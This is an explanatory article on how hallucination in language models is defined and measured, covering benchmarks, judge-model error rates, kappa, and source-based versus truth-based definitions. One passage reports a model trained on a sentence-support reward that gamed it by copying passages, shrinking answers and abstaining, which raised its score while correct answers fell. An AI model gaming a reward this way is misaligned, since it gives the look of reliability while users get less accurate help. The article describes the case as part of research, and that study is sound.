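# What Counts as a Hallucination in a Language Model, and Who Decides

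## How an answer comes to be counted as a hallucination

A language model is usually said to hallucinate, roughly, when it states as fact something that is false or that the material it was given doesn't support. Much of the disagreement about what counts as a hallucination arises because an answer can meet one of these conditions and not the other. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A model is given a passage which says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London, and is asked where Holmes lives. It replies that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. A researcher who works on summarization, where the model has to stick to the supplied text, might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on open-domain question answering, where models answer from general knowledge,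 might not, because the reply is true.

The two researchers agree about Holmes and about what the model wrote, but they disagree about what to check the reply against, which each of them decided before reading it. This matters because people quote hallucination figures as if they all measured the same thing. Liu and colleagues point out that when a company reports that a technique cuts hallucinations by 40%, it isn't clear what has decreased or whether it would decrease anywhere else.

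### From an answer to a percentage

Most published hallucination rates come from the same procedure. An evaluator chooses questions, runs a model on them, splits the answers into statements, compares the statements with a reference, decides which ones fail, and divides the number of failures by a total. A choice at any of these steps can change the rate substantially.

A model's hallucination rate depends partly on which questions it is asked. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) describes a test of 4,326 short factual questions written by hired trainers. Each question needed a single indisputable answer that wouldn't change over time, and most had to have already made GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 hallucinate. Because most of the questions were picked for being hard for OpenAI's own models, the error rate on SimpleQA is a poor guide to how often an ordinary user gets a wrong answer. In *The Labeling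 Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, by Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), one annotator checked 900 answers from three small open models, using the same rule throughout. The hallucination rate was 30.3% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 72.3% on HotpotQA, whose questions require the model to combine several facts.

A model's hallucination rate also depends on the conditions under which it answers. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) put 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medicine and code to a range of models, and followed each with further turns of conversation. Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of about 60% without web search and about 30% with it. The layout of the input can also change the rate. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about small simulated worlds, and GPT-4o's rate was 6.8%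 when the scene was a structured list of objects but 13.6% when it was a map drawn in text characters. The instructions may also tell the model that it can decline to answer. A response such as "I don't know" is an abstention, and whoever calculates the rate must later decide whether to include abstentions in the total.

The next step is to split the answer into claims, which are single statements that a grader can judge true or false. The Holmes reply makes two claims, that Holmes is fictional and that he has no real address. SimpleQA skips this step and grades each short answer whole. That doesn't work well for long answers, so Fan and colleagues use a language model to extract the claims, keeping only those that come with both a citation and some content the citation is supposed to support. Ten answers gave more than 120 claims. If the extractor leaves out a false claim, that claim isn't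 counted.

The reference is the text or stored answer that the model's output is compared with. SimpleQA uses an answer that two trainers agreed on independently. HalluHard uses whatever web pages and PDFs its checking program can fetch for the claim. HalluWorld uses the state of the simulation itself, so a program can work out the right answer without human labelling.

References can also be faulty. OpenAI estimates that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are defective, because the wording is ambiguous or websites conflict, so even a perfect model could lose marks on them. *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a news passage that misprints the title of Taylor Swift's album *1989* as *1988*. A summary that includes the title cannot be both true and faithful to that passage. Checking only part of a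 reference can also cause errors. SAFE, an older checking program that many researchers still use, checks claims against only the snippets that a search engine returns. As Fan and colleagues note, it can reject a true claim because the supporting passage is further down the page, or accept a false one because a snippet is loosely worded.

The grader is the person or system that makes the comparison, and its decision is the verdict. It can be a person, an ordinary program or another language model, called a judge model. Judge models are popular because checking by hand is slow. The two postgraduates who checked those 120-odd claims for HalluHard needed around ten hours, since they had to understand the cited papers first.

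The grader also needs a list of possible verdicts and a rule for borderline cases. SimpleQA has three verdicts: correct, incorrect and not attempted. One of its sample questions asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the stored answer is Wout Weghorst. Under OpenAI's rules, a response that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk probably scored too is incorrect, even though it admits some doubt. In HalluHard, by contrast, a claim fails if the cited source doesn't exist or doesn't contain what the model attributes to it.

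The last step is to divide the number of wrong answers by a total, and the result depends on which questions the total includes. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstained on 52% of questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The older model therefore ranks slightly higher on correct answers but much lower on wrong answers as a share of all questions. If the total includes only the questions each model tried to answer, the error rates become 54% for the newer model and 76% for the older one, and the gap between them shrinks from 49 percentage points to 22.

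The way a study averages its results can also change the hallucination rate. HalluHard pools all the claims and divides the number of bad ones by the total. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026) instead calculates the share of bad claims within each piece of model reasoning and then averages the shares. Suppose one answer has one bad claim out of two and another has one bad claim out of ten. Pooling gives 2 out of 12, or 17%, while averaging 50% and 10% gives 30%.

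### How the word changed its meaning

"Hallucination" was originally a positive term in AI. *AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024) traces an early use to computer vision around 2000, where it meant filling in plausible missing detail to sharpen a blurry image.

In language research, "hallucination" came to mean a fault. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) gave the German sentence "Schaue um dich herum" ("Look around you") to translation systems that had each been trained on one narrow kind of text. The system trained on translations of the Koran produced "Take heed of your own souls." Older statistical systems tended to leave some German words untranslated, which at least warned the reader. The neural system's output was often good English with no connection to the German, and Koehn and Knowles worried that such "hallucinated content"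 would mislead anyone using it to get the gist. Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, used "hallucinations" as their term for translations completely unrelated to the source.

Summarization researchers then adopted a stricter standard. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) defines a summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacks support in the document, even if that part is true. By this standard, annotators found hallucinations in 76.9% of the one-sentence summaries that BBC journalists had written for their own articles, mostly because the journalists had added background that the articles did not state.

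Chatbots changed the meaning again, because people who ask a chatbot a question usually don't supply a document for the answer to be faithful to. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes the Merriam-Webster dictionary's definition, "a plausible but false or misleading response generated by an artificial intelligence algorithm." Neither this definition nor OpenAI's 2025 wording, "plausible but false statements", mentions a source document.

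The early definitions of hallucination were written for translation and summarization systems that are now obsolete, but newer definitions have not replaced them. Maleki and colleagues collected 333 records that define the term, from publications up to October 2023, and found no consistent meaning among them. Some of the publications they reviewed object to the word itself, arguing that software has no senses to deceive and that the metaphor adds to the stigma around mental illness. Proposed replacements include "confabulation" and "fabrication", but neither has caught on, and neither specifies what a grader should check a claim against.

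### When the grader gets it wrong

Graders make mistakes even when the rule is clear. A false positive is a sound claim that the grader marks as a hallucination, and a false negative is a hallucination that the grader misses. In the invented example below, a judge model and a careful human grade the same 100 claims, and we treat the human's verdicts as correct.

| | Judge model: hallucination | Judge model: fine | Total |
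|---|---|---|---|
| Human: hallucination | 14 | 6 (false negatives) | 20 |
| Human: fine | 10 (false positives) | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The judge model's labels give a hallucination rate of 24%, when the correct rate is 20%. The judge wrongly flags 10 of the 80 fine claims, a false-positive rate of 12.5%, and misses 6 of the 20 hallucinations, a false-negative rate of 30%. False positives raise the measured rate and false negatives lower it, so the errors can cancel out. With six false positives instead of ten, the measured rate would have been exactly 20%, even with twelve claims mislabeled.

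(Readers who look up the original papers should check which outcome counts as "positive". In OpenAI's description of SimpleQA, a grader's false negative is a correct answer that the grader failed to accept. In the table above that would be a false *positive*.)

The judge and the human agree on 84 claims out of 100. That sounds good until we notice that a "grader" which approved every claim without reading it would agree with the human on 80. Cohen's kappa, written $\kappa$, corrects for this:

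$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each grader assigned verdicts at random in their own overall proportions. In the example, they would both say "hallucination" on 0.24 × 0.20 = 4.8% of claims and "fine" on 0.76 × 0.80 = 60.8%, so $p_e$ is 0.656. Kappa is then (0.84 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656), or about 0.53. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the grader that approves everything.

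Reported kappas vary a lot. Two people who independently labelled 300 of the answers in the study by Valjakka and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.808. Judge models do worse on harder material. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports on an automatic checker that flagged 606 claims in answers about heart disease. Human auditors found that 284 of the flags were real hallucinations and 235 were the checker's own errors, so nearly four flags in ten were false positives. A second judge model then reviewed the 606 flagged claims and 300 that the checker had accepted. It agreed with the checker 74.2% of the time, for a kappa of 0.505. It confirmed 234 of the 284 real hallucinations, but it also agreed with the checker on 113 of the 235 errors. Kappa counts agreement between two judge models whether both are right or both make the same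 mistake.

Kappa doesn't reflect the choice of rule either. The annotators for *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a shared competition in hallucination detection, reached kappas between 0.94 and 0.98, which is near-perfect agreement. Their guidelines classified a wrong answer as a hallucination if the model presented it as fact, but as a mere error if the model showed hesitation. OpenAI's rules for SimpleQA make no exception for hesitation, and the company treats the error rate on that test as the hallucination rate. Two teams could each follow their own guidelines almost perfectly and still disagree about whether the same hesitant wrong answer is a hallucination.

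### Four views

Researchers have defended four main views of what the rule should be. One is that a hallucination is a claim its source doesn't support, whether or not the claim is true. On this view the reply about Holmes looks like a hallucination. Another is that a hallucination is a false claim, in which case the reply isn't one, since Holmes doesn't have an address. A third is that a model hallucinates when it guesses, stating as fact something it doesn't know, and that an openly hesitant wrong answer is a lesser failing. The fourth is that nobody can settle whether the reply is a hallucination until somebody writes down an evaluation contract, which fixes the statements to be judged, the grader and the deadline for the verdict. Liu and colleagues make a closely related demand, that researchers first specify what counts as true.

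## The view that a hallucination is a claim its source does not support

This view's criterion is reference faithfulness, which means that the reference must support every claim, even a true one. The reference is the source the model had to work from, such as an article to summarize, a contract to explain or pages a search tool fetched.

Sometimes it's clearly right to mark a true sentence as a fault, even though doing so can seem perverse. Suppose a tenant pastes a lease into a chatbot and asks what it requires of someone moving out. The lease doesn't mention notice, but the model's answer includes "You must give one month's notice", which is the law where the tenant lives. The tenant asked about the lease, and will now believe that it has a notice clause.

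Some evaluations build this kind of request into every question. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,719 requests about documents of up to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Each prompt instructs the model to answer from the document alone, even where outside knowledge conflicts with it, and one informative claim without support fails the whole answer. In one request, the document is about the prosecution of medical marijuana cases, and the user asks, "What did the first circuit conclude?" A model that adds a further detail of the ruling from memory has disobeyed the instruction, even if the detail is correct.

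Under this criterion, the grader also doesn't have to decide what is true. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, propose that a source P supports a claim s if an ordinary reader would accept the sentence "According to P, s". In their example, P is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release date of his album *Wonderwall Music* as November 1968. The claim that Harrison was 25 when the album came out passes, although the paragraph doesn't state his age. Two graders with opposite beliefs about a drug or an election can still agree on what a paragraph states, and anyone who doubts their verdict can check the paragraph.

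### Contradicting the source and going beyond it

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) helped standardize the distinction between two kinds of unsupported claim. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic hallucination is a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts.

If the source is the single sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London," the claim that Holmes lives in Paris is an intrinsic hallucination. The claim that Arthur Conan Doyle invented Holmes is true, but it's an extrinsic hallucination because the source doesn't mention an author. The claim that Agatha Christie invented Holmes is also extrinsic, and a grader who has only the source can't tell which of these two claims is true. In the reply that opened the previous section, "He has no real address" is intrinsic because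 it contradicts the passage, and "he is a fictional character" is extrinsic because the passage doesn't say so.

Researchers define intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations differently. For Maynez and colleagues, an intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the document, and an extrinsic one brings in material from elsewhere. In one of their examples, the article mentioned both Sadiq Khan and the office of mayor of London, and the summary called Khan a "former London mayor". They classed this as intrinsic, but the article neither confirmed nor contradicted it, so it would be extrinsic under a definition that requires intrinsic hallucinations to contradict the source. Figures for "intrinsic hallucination" from different papers may therefore count different things. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that both terms assume a single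 explicit input, which many chatbot conversations don't have.

Excusing true additions lowers a writer's hallucination rate much more when the writer knows the subject than when most of the additions are wrong. Maynez and colleagues had annotators look up the unsupported material in summaries by four systems, and over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were false. In the best system's output, 73.1% of summaries contained a hallucination by the strict rule. Excusing the summaries that all three annotators judged to be true lowers that only to 65.3%. The BBC journalists' own summaries failed the strict rule about as often, but Maynez and colleagues presumed them to be factual and didn't check them. If they were right, excusing true additions would bring the journalists' rate down to about zero. Current models contain far more knowledge than those of 2020, so the choice of rule is more important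 now.

Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above search results, are a recent example. Oumi, a company that builds AI models, tested them with SimpleQA questions in early 2026 at the request of the *New York Times*. About 91% of the overviews contained the right answer, but only 39% were both right and fully supported by the pages they cited. Of the individual claims, 67% had support. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, accuracy improved when Google switched from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, but the share of correct answers that lacked full support rose from 37% to 56%. An evaluator who checked only the answers would have missed that they had become harder for readers to confirm from the links.

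Oumi counted an overview as right if it answered the question, but as fully supported only if every sentence had backing, so some of the unsupported sentences in the right overviews may well have been false. Oumi also compared the overviews only with the linked passages, and couldn't know what other sources Gemini had used. Google objected that SimpleQA isn't representative of real searches and contains wrong answers.

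Even researchers who use the strict definition don't always think that a true addition makes a summary worse. Maynez and colleagues favour allowing true background knowledge, and mention that a good sports report draws on an understanding of the game. Ji and colleagues write that true additions could improve summaries. Whether an addition is welcome therefore depends largely on what the user asked for. Someone who asks what a lease requires has reason to object to one, while someone who wants a readable introduction to a news story may be glad of it.

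### Van Deemter's logical analysis

"Support" and "contradict" are logical notions, and van Deemter (2024) tries to make their logic explicit in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*. The paper begins with systems that turn structured data into text, because their source is just a short list of facts. In its main example, the input lists three facts about a place x: it is a restaurant, the food is Italian and the price is low.

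Van Deemter applies three existing classifications to this input. Dušek and Kasner (2020) count a hallucination whenever the output doesn't follow from the input, and an omission whenever the input doesn't follow from the output. Ji and colleagues distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic hallucination but don't discuss omission. Thomson and Reiter (2020) sort errors by what went wrong, such as an incorrect number, name or word. The three classifications often conflict, and each puts errors with different practical risks under one label.

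The proposed synthesis tests whether the output follows from the input and whether the input follows from the output. A statement B follows from a statement A, written $A \models B$, if B is true in every situation in which A is true. If neither the input nor the output follows from the other, the synthesis also tests whether they contradict each other, written $\text{input} \models \neg\,\text{output}$.

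| Output | Input ⊨ output? | Output ⊨ input? | Van Deemter | Dušek and Kasner | Ji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x is an affordable Italian restaurant | yes | yes | 0: well matched | no error | no error |
| x is an Italian restaurant | yes | no | 1: too weak | omission | no category |
| x is an affordable veggie Italian restaurant | no | yes | 2: too strong | hallucination | extrinsic |
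| x is a veggie restaurant | no | no | 3a: independent | hallucination and omission | extrinsic |
| x is an affordable Norwegian restaurant | no | no | 3b: contradictory | hallucination and omission | intrinsic |

Dušek and Kasner's scheme can't distinguish the last two rows, and Ji and colleagues' scheme can't distinguish the two vegetarian rows. The synthesis distinguishes all five and also has subcategories for empty and impossible outputs. "x is Italian or not" is a tautology, so it follows from any input and belongs under "too weak" (1b). "x is a veggie steak restaurant" contradicts itself, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so it belongs under "too strong" (2b).

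The same test works on numbers. Suppose the input to a weather report is that the temperature is above 22°C.

- "Above 21" is too weak. It's true whenever the input is, but 21.5 degrees would make it true and the input false.
- "Above 23" is too strong. It guarantees the input, but the input doesn't guarantee it, since the temperature might be 22.5.
- "Below 25" is independent. At 24 degrees both statements are true, at 30 only the input is, and at 10 only the output is.
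- "Below 22" is contradictory, because no temperature makes both statements true.

If it's actually 24 degrees outside, "above 23" and "below 25" are both true, but both are still hallucinations. As van Deemter acknowledges, the analysis does not depend on whether a claim is true in the real world.

Van Deemter concedes many other limits. Ordinary language is vague, and it isn't clear whether "It's a warm day" follows from a temperature above 22. A program that took words literally might count "wall-to-wall sunshine" as a hallucination because the input doesn't mention walls. The categories don't measure how much an output adds or leaves out, or how much the error matters, which would be a serious gap for a system that advises doctors. They also don't reflect the topic, so "The cat is on the mat" belongs in the same category as "x is a veggie restaurant" because both are logically independent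 of the restaurant data.

Probable inferences are harder still to classify. Van Deemter describes a pilot study of advertisements in which some added information was very likely given the input, and leaves open whether to call it hallucination. The annotators also had instructions to overlook claims such as "This place has an amazing atmosphere", because a customer would struggle to disprove them in court. Van Deemter notes that this arguably replaces the question of whether a claim follows from the input with whether it is true.

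The full scheme applies only when the system's task is to express everything in its input. A summary is supposed to leave things out, so only the requirement that the output follow from the input applies unchanged to summaries. When someone asks a chatbot an open question, it's hard to identify any input that the answer should express, and van Deemter thinks the grader would then have to judge whether the answer is true.

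### The rule in a grading tool

Software developers can now use ready-made versions of the source-based rule, such as the *Hallucination scorer* in Mastra, a toolkit for building AI agents. A judge model checks each claim in the output against the "context", the reference text the developer supplies, and the score is the share of claims that fail. According to the documentation, claims absent from the context count as hallucinations, as do opinions the context doesn't support. Words like "might" and "possibly" are allowed in statements about facts in the context, but a claim about anything else still counts as a hallucination when it includes them.

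Mastra's sample context has three sentences about the first iPhone: its announcement on January 9, 2007, its release on June 29, and its introduction by Steve Jobs at Macworld. Suppose a model makes four claims:

1. The iPhone was announced on January 9, 2007.
2. Jobs introduced it at Macworld.
3. That year's Macworld was in San Francisco.
4. The phone went on sale in August.

The context supports the first two claims. The third is true but missing from the context, and the fourth contradicts the context, so the hallucination score is 2/4, or 50%. With a context this short, many true claims would count as hallucinations.

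Another widely used kind of score would give a different result. In DeepEval's *Faithfulness* documentation, a claim passes if it doesn't contradict the context. By that rule the San Francisco claim passes, and only one claim in four fails. But the Q&A on the same page gives a stricter rule, under which a real-world truth absent from the retrieved text "still counts as unfaithful". Another tool, Ragas, has a score also called *Faithfulness*, which counts only claims that the context supports.

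The contradiction-only rule gives odd results when there's little to contradict. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a model that answered medical questions using retrieved passages had DeepEval faithfulness scores between 0.893 and 0.902. When the researchers removed the passages, the score rose to 0.978. They treat the rise as an artifact, since an answer can't contradict a context that doesn't exist. Mastra's rule would fail every claim in the answers given without passages.

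A model can satisfy the strict rule by writing very little, and Mastra gives an empty output a perfect score. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, by rewarding it for the share of its sentences that a checker found to be supported by the retrieved passages. On one set of questions, that share rose from 87.1% to 98.9%. But the share of its text that the model copied from the passages rose from 38.8% to 72.8%, its average answer shrank from 74 words to 14, and its score for including the correct answers fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. With a penalty for copying, the model declined to answer 64.5% of the questions.

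In van Deemter's terms, these scores check whether the output follows from the input but don't detect outputs that are too weak. Jacovi and colleagues therefore have judge models first disqualify answers that don't address the request. In one of their examples, a user asks for the reasons revenue fell and gets a useless reply that the financial report fully supports: "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue."

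### When the source is wrong

The main objection to the source-based view is that it doesn't count a false claim as a hallucination if a false source supports it. In the weather report example, the input is a temperature above 22. If the sensor is broken and it's really 15 degrees, "The temperature is above 21" is false, but it isn't a hallucination on this view because it follows from the input.

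Vectara's hallucination evaluation model, a free grading program, comes with a starker example. The source is "The capital of France is Berlin" and the answer is "The capital of France is Paris". Vectara calls the answer "factual but hallucinated", and the program scores it 0.011 on a scale from 0 (no support) to 1 (full support). By the same definition, an answer of "Berlin" would not be a hallucination. A reader who takes "hallucination" as a warning that a statement is false would expect the opposite verdicts.

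Rashkin and colleagues reply that the quality of a source should be measured separately. They deliberately avoid judging whether claims are true. To find out whether an answer is true, they say, an evaluator must also assess the source, and the system's developer can choose trustworthy sources in the first place. Separate measurements also help the developer find what to fix, which is the document collection if an answer is false but supported, and the model or its instructions if the answer lacks support.

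Some evaluators already apply this view. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), about a Danish encyclopedia's question-answering system, includes instructions that require its judge model to ignore its own knowledge and treat anything the sources don't explicitly support as unsupported. The judge scores the quality of the retrieved sources separately. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) proposes taking questions that a model already answers correctly without any documents, then supplying accurate documents, misleading ones or a mixture. If the model then gets a question wrong, the documents are probably the cause.

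There is also evidence that sticking to a document and knowing facts are different abilities. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scores them separately. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 69.9% on answering from documents and 30.7% on answering from memory, while OpenAI's o3 got 36.2% and 57.1%. A single combined score would not show that the two models have opposite weaknesses.

The reply works only if somebody checks the sources. The Decoder reports that Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most common among 5,380 sources cited in the AI Overviews that Oumi examined, and a Facebook post may be weak evidence for a claim. It's also easy to mistake a measure of support for a measure of factual correctness. Mastra's documentation describes its scorer as evaluating whether a model "generates factually correct information", but comparing the output with the context can't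 establish that if the context is wrong.

The reply also doesn't settle what a model should do when it notices that its source is mistaken. Under the rule Jacovi and colleagues use, "The document gives Berlin, but the capital of France is Paris" would fail because the document doesn't support the second half. "According to the document, the capital of France is Berlin" would pass, and it's true, but it wouldn't tell the reader that the document is wrong.

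## The view that a hallucination is a claim that is false

An answer contains a hallucination, on this view, if it makes a false claim, whether or not any reference mentions the matter. A grader would therefore fail "The capital of France is Berlin" whatever the source document says. OpenAI's researchers also take this view, defining hallucinations as "plausible but false statements". They treat hallucinations as a special case of error, so a misspelling, for instance, is a different kind of mistake.

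The researchers' examples concern one of their own, Adam Kalai. They asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong. They also asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in the autumn. Nobody had given the models a document that their answers could depart from, but the answers are clearly the kind of failure people complain about.

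The best argument for this view is that most people who ask a chatbot a question want to know the answer. They care about a document, or about what the model read in training, only so far as it helps with that. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* mentions lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting legal research containing cases that a model had made up. Showing that the cases also appeared on a website in the model's training data would hardly have helped them.

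### What graders use in place of the world

This view is hard to apply because graders cannot compare an answer directly with the world. They have to check it against a record, search results or a person who ought to know, so their verdict is only as reliable as that source.

Checking a claim against a source is occasionally about as good as checking it against the fact itself. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that replies that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, and they check the reply against the official Nobel records, which name Jon Fosse. Those records can hardly be wrong, because the official decision is what makes someone the winner, but very few facts have a record like that.

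Tests for false claims usually use an encyclopedia as a stand-in for the truth. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, checks the claims in models' long answers against Wikipedia. Annotators who reviewed 500 of these claims by hand found that Wikipedia neither supported nor refuted 5% of them. The automatic grader treats such claims as hallucinations, although some may well be true. The grader also failed to find the relevant Wikipedia passage 15.4% of the time. For example, it found no good passage for the claim that human hair consists of keratin, but the judge model still accepted the claim, possibly from information learned in training.

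A catalogue search can also miss something real because it is listed under another name. In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) asked models to write Python programs and looked up every imported package in the Python Package Index, a public catalogue. They counted a package as hallucinated if the catalogue had no entry for it. One package that failed was "rest_framework", which exists and is used by many websites. The catalogue lists it as "djangorestframework", so a search for the name programmers type in their code can miss it.

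The remaining option is to ask a person. The researchers behind TruthfulQA, an older test of common misconceptions, wrote its answers themselves. Bang and colleagues reviewed the questions on which Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, was marked wrong. One question asks who said "Sometimes a cigar is just a cigar", and the stored answer is that nobody knows. Llama replied that people often attribute the line to Freud but that there is no solid evidence for this, and it was marked wrong. According to another stored answer, there is no strong scientific evidence that kindergarten is crucial to children's development, though some studies suggest otherwise. Bang and colleagues think that more than 200 of the answers marked wrong, about a quarter of the test, could have been right. The usual scoring method is partly responsible, because it uses the probability the model assigns to each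 of several fixed answers instead of what the model would have written.

Ravichander and colleagues pick a single "source of truth" for each of their tasks, and accept that a different source could lead to different verdicts. In practice, then, a grader who checks whether claims are true also compares them with a text, much as a grader of summaries does. But the grader checking for truth chooses the text, and has to change the verdict if the text turns out to be wrong.

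### Separating hallucination from factuality

Bang and colleagues propose removing truth from the definition of hallucination. They use "factuality" for whether an answer is correct about the world, and define a hallucination as output inconsistent with what the model had access to, either its training data or its input. They keep the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but redefine an extrinsic hallucination as a claim that is inconsistent with the training data and that the input neither supports nor refutes. They credit earlier researchers with distinguishing hallucination from factuality, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* has since adopted the distinction.

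On this definition, a false claim need not be a hallucination. Bang and colleagues give the example of a model whose training data stop in September 2023. If it still names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics host after the Paris games, it is wrong but hasn't hallucinated. A model does hallucinate if it praises the unusual book collection at Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that doesn't exist.

They mainly argue that the two faults need different remedies. A model that describes imaginary bookshops should learn to say that it doesn't know, while a model that has absorbed a wrong or outdated fact needs better information, for instance from a search tool. They also argue that establishing what is true can be hard and sometimes controversial, whereas the training data are at least a definite body of text. So they don't count a disputed claim as a hallucination if anything in the training data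 supports it.

Kalai and Santosh Vempala, two of OpenAI's co-authors, gave a stricter version of this idea in an earlier mathematical framework, which modelled training data as a random sample of documents. *Innovation* (2026) explains that a "fact" in this framework is any statement with some chance of appearing in such documents, whether or not it is true. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinates if and only if it produces statements that are absent from Wikipedia. Taken literally, this would count a correct multiplication as a hallucination if nobody had written it down before. Bang and colleagues' phrase "not consistent with" is looser, and leaves it unclear whether a new but true statement would count.

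### How HalluLens tests for it

HalluLens uses existing tests, including Vectara's, for intrinsic hallucination and has three new tasks for extrinsic hallucination. The program generates new questions for each evaluation so that a model can't have memorized the answers.

In the first task, a language model writes 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia pages that range from obscure to very well connected. One question asks who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951. A judge model, Llama 3.1 70B, decides first whether a tested model's answer is a refusal and then whether it matches the stored answer. A refusal counts as a separate fault, because the answers are all in Wikipedia and Bang and colleagues assume that the tested models trained on it. The second task has 250 questions that need at least a paragraph to answer. A larger judge model splits each answer into claims and compares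 every claim with the most similar passages it finds in Wikipedia. Its verdicts matched those of human annotators only 76.8% of the time, so small differences in scores on this task don't mean much.

In the third task, models are asked about things that don't exist. Some of the names are scrambled from the names of real animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, such as "Penapis lusitanica". Others are names of businesses, events and brands that language models made up. A model fails if it answers as though the thing were real. The program uses a search engine to check that the made-up names are unused, though the search could miss a small business with no website.

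Bang and colleagues tested 13 models, all from 2024 and long since superseded. Four of them show how far the results can diverge:

| Model | Short questions refused | Short answers wrong, when not refused | Claims in long answers supported | Nonexistent things accepted as real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 45.2% | 71.0% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8% | 26.8% | 56.9% | 6.9% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.7% | 56.2% | 57.0% | 36.9% |
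| Mistral 7B | 7.8% | 81.2% | 39.5% | 86.4% |

GPT-4o answered nearly everything and got the most short questions right, 52.6% against 31.6% for Llama 3.1 405B. Llama refused more often, but it was wrong less often when it did answer, and it rarely accepted nonexistent things as real. Frequent refusal didn't ensure accurate answers, since Claude 3 Sonnet refused as often as Llama but was wrong about twice as often when it answered. GPT-4o accepted 65.9% of the scrambled names of species and medicines, but only 18.7% of the made-up names of businesses, events and brands.

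These results are useful but don't depend much on the new definition. If a model names the wrong general as MacArthur's replacement, its answer is false and conflicts with Wikipedia. A description of an animal that doesn't exist is likewise a hallucination on either view. Bang and colleagues note that about 80% of the questions in SimpleQA draw on Wikipedia, and that SimpleQA ranks models in a similar order to their own short questions. The two definitions classify an answer differently when the training data contain the error, and none of the three tasks tests such cases.

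### Sorting false claims by where they came from

HALoGEN does look for them. Outside tasks such as summarization, Ravichander and colleagues define a hallucination as a claim that conflicts with established knowledge, so they belong with OpenAI here. But they also searched large collections of training text for the origin of some of the errors, which they sort into three types:

- **Type A:** the correct fact was in the training data, and the model got it wrong anyway.
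- **Type B:** the training data contained the false claim, or contained something that is false when taken out of context.
- **Type C:** neither the correct fact nor the false one was there, and the model made something up.

The type of error depended heavily on the subject. When models gave the wrong college for a US senator, the right one was often in the training text (type A). When they described meetings between people whose lives never overlapped, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, the two names seldom appeared together in any document, so there was little evidence of type B. Type B was common for software packages. The training text contained 28 of the 73 packages that the open model OLMo had apparently hallucinated, and 21 of the 29 from Llama 3 70B.

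The package figures probably overstate how often models copy errors. Ravichander and colleagues examined five packages per model and found that some were in the catalogue under another name. The lookup was wrong about names like "rest_framework", which the training text had used correctly. Other packages were local files that worked only within one project.

Still, the figures show roughly how much the choice of definition matters. Ravichander and colleagues count all 73 of OLMo's packages as hallucinations. Bang and colleagues' definition would exclude 28 of them, leaving 45, if every appearance in the training text counts as support.

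### A falsehood the model has read

Ravichander and colleagues give an example that can be worked through under each definition. Suppose a model's training data include news articles that correctly report that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii, and many pages from conspiracy websites that claim he was born in Kenya. When asked where Obama was born, the model answers "Kenya".

Under OpenAI's definition this is a hallucination, because the claim is false but plausible to some people. It doesn't matter where the model learned it. OpenAI's researchers list "garbage in, garbage out" among the causes of such errors and give conspiracy theories as an example.

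Under Bang and colleagues' definition, the answer is a failure of factuality and not a hallucination, because the conspiracy pages support it and they exclude content supported by "any part of the training data". In HALoGEN it is a hallucination of both type A and type B, since the correct fact was also in the training data. If the model had answered "Norway", and no page in its training data had suggested this, everyone would call the answer a hallucination.

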